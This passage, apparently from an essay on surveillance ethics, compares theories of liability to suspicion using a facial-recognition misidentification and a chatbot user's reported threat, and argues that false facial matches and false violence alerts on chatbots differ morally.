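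The two views lead to the same conclusion about Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's cameras wrongly matched with his brother, because he had done nothing to attract suspicion. They differ about the man who told Claude that he had bought a rifle to kill Anthropic's chief executive and later said he was joking. If he was joking, a police visit did not wrong him on Nathan's view, but it may have on McMahan's. A person can also be liable without being guilty. *Surveillance without baddies* discusses whether people who catch a virus through no fault of their own can be liable to surveillance because they might infect others. The owner of a hacked account that spreads abuse images is in a similar position.

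A single count of false alerts doesn't show these differences. False matches by facial recognition fall mostly on people who happen to resemble someone, while false alerts about violence on a chatbot fall mostly on people who wrote something violent, often for a good reason such as fiction or research. If it matters whether people are responsible for the suspicion, a false facial match is worse than a false violence alert with the same consequences. An operator's staff could record the kind of each false alert when they review it, without collecting anything more about people who are never flagged.
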